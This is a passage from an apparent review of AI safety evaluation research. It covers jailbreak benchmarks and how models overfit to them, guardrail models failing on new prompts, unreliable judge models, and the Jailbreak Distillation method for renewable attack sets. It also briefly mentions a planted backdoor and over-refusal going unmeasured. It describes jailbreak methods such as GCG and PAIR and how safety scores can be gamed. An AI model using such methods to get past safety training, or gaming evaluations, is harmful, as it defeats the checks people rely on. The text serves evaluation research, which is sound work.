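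The defence marks where each request begins and ends, so the optimiser can tell a user's text from genuine feedback. It reduced the rise from 23 points to 7 without lowering the genuine helpfulness score. But compliance still peaked at 15%, compared with 5% without faked scores, so by that measure the defence removed about 60% of the attack's effect. It also can't help when the scoring service is compromised, because the false scores then arrive as genuine feedback. For that case, Zhao and colleagues suggest using several independent metrics and investigating strong disagreements between them, but they have not tried it.

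### Published attacks as training targets

Safety benchmarks can also mislead without an attacker. Many consist of a fixed, public list of harmful requests, sometimes combined with *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that training on such a list, or on similar material, makes a model look more robust than it is.

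Their example is R2D2, a model trained to resist an attack called GCG. GCG searches for text that makes a model begin its answer with a set phrase of agreement, because a model that begins this way may go on to carry out the request. R2D2 was also fairly resistant to other attacks that try to produce such a phrase, but it remained vulnerable to PAIR, which uses a language model to rewrite the request and relies less on the phrase.

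Beyer and colleagues also measured how likely different models were to begin an answer with this kind of phrase when given a harmless request for a blog post about a programming library. Many of the safety-trained models were extremely unlikely to do so. They had probably learned to avoid the wording of published attacks, much as a model trained against a monitor can learn to avoid the signs of cheating.

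In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found a similar weakness in guardrail models, which screen requests before they reach the main model. He tested ten of them on prompts from public datasets and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell by only 6.5 points. Young suspects that the guardrails' training data included public test prompts, but he has no direct evidence. The new prompts may also have been harder to recognise, because many presented harmful requests as business or research work. Either way, a score on public data is a poor guide to how well a guardrail handles new prompts, since the two models' accuracy fell by such different amounts on the same prompts.

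### Searching for a judge's mistakes

A safety benchmark also needs a judge to decide whether an attack worked, usually a language model that anyone can download. Some attacks try many prompts and stop when the judge labels an answer harmful, so any false alarm counts as a success. If the judge wrongly labels 1% of safe answers as harmful, an attacker who gets only safe answers in 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of at least one false success. Best-of-n selection with a faulty score has the same problem. Someone who wants to cause real harm can also use the judge to rank thousands of attempts, then check only the most promising few by hand.

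Two widely used judges often disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Beyer and colleagues used both to assess more than five million answers from ten attacks on 25 models. The resulting success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks and up to 24 for particular models, so the choice of judge can change which model looks safest.

They also reanalysed a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. According to an automated judge, o1 responded safely to about 88% and Claude to 79%, a difference that chance is very unlikely to explain. Human reviewers put the figures at 92% and 90%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The judge had underrated the safety of both models, but it underrated Claude's more.

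Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results from more than one judge and checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. To stop developers from training on the test, they want datasets split into training and test sets, and they propose creating new held-out sets regularly, such as every quarter. They acknowledge that larger and more careful evaluations cost more, and that small public datasets let researchers with little computing power test ideas quickly.

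### A renewable set of attacks

New held-out sets are practical only if they are cheap to make. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, automate most of the work:

1. They take 200 harmful goals from HarmBench.
2. They run published jailbreak methods against four small open models, which gives them a large pool of candidate prompts.
3. They test every candidate on all four models and select 500, favouring those that work on the most models.

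Anyone who needs a new edition can run the process again, with newer models and attack methods if they are available. All the models under test receive the same prompts, which makes the comparison fairer than it would be with a separate attack for each model.

Zhang and colleagues compared two of their selection rules with existing benchmarks on ten models that had no part in the construction. The last column of the table counts the pairs of models, out of 45, whose success rates differed clearly enough that their confidence intervals did not overlap:

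| Benchmark | Average attack success | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.4% | 34 |
| WildJailbreaks | 63.2% | 39 |
| Jailbreak Distillation, most successful prompts overall | 81.8% | 32 |
| Jailbreak Distillation, prompts balanced across goals | 73.3% | 38 |

The selection step accounts for much of the improvement, since prompts drawn at random from the same pool succeeded only 53.1% of the time. But the prompts with the highest success rate distinguished fewer models than HarmBench did. When most prompts work on most models, differences between the models are harder to see. Balancing the prompts across goals lowered the success rate somewhat but distinguished six more pairs of models.

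In a wider test, the most successful prompts worked more than 60% of the time on each of 13 held-out models. But their success rate was only 7% on Llama3-8B-RR, a model hardened against jailbreaks.

A renewable benchmark is useful only if its editions give similar results. When Zhang and colleagues generated a second edition without any prompts from the first, the two rankings of the ten models disagreed on only four of the 45 pairs of models. Building the benchmark without the Llama or Gemma models also had little effect on the scores of other models from those families, so the benchmark does not seem to be biased for or against models related to those used to build it.

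The benchmark covers only English. It also does not measure over-refusal, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score, and the backdoor that BenchDoor planted with FalseReject would not lower the score. Zhang and colleagues also stress that their method does not replace red-teaming, in which people or programs look for new ways to make a particular model fail.

It is less clear how well renewing the benchmark prevents overfitting. The editions gave similar results for models whose developers had seen neither. A developer could run the published process to produce training material, as with Trashchenkov's generator of engineering tasks, and the next edition might contain very similar attacks. One could test this by training a model on one edition and evaluating it on the next. If the model does well on the next edition but still fails against a new kind of attack,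 new prompts are not enough and each edition also needs new attack methods.
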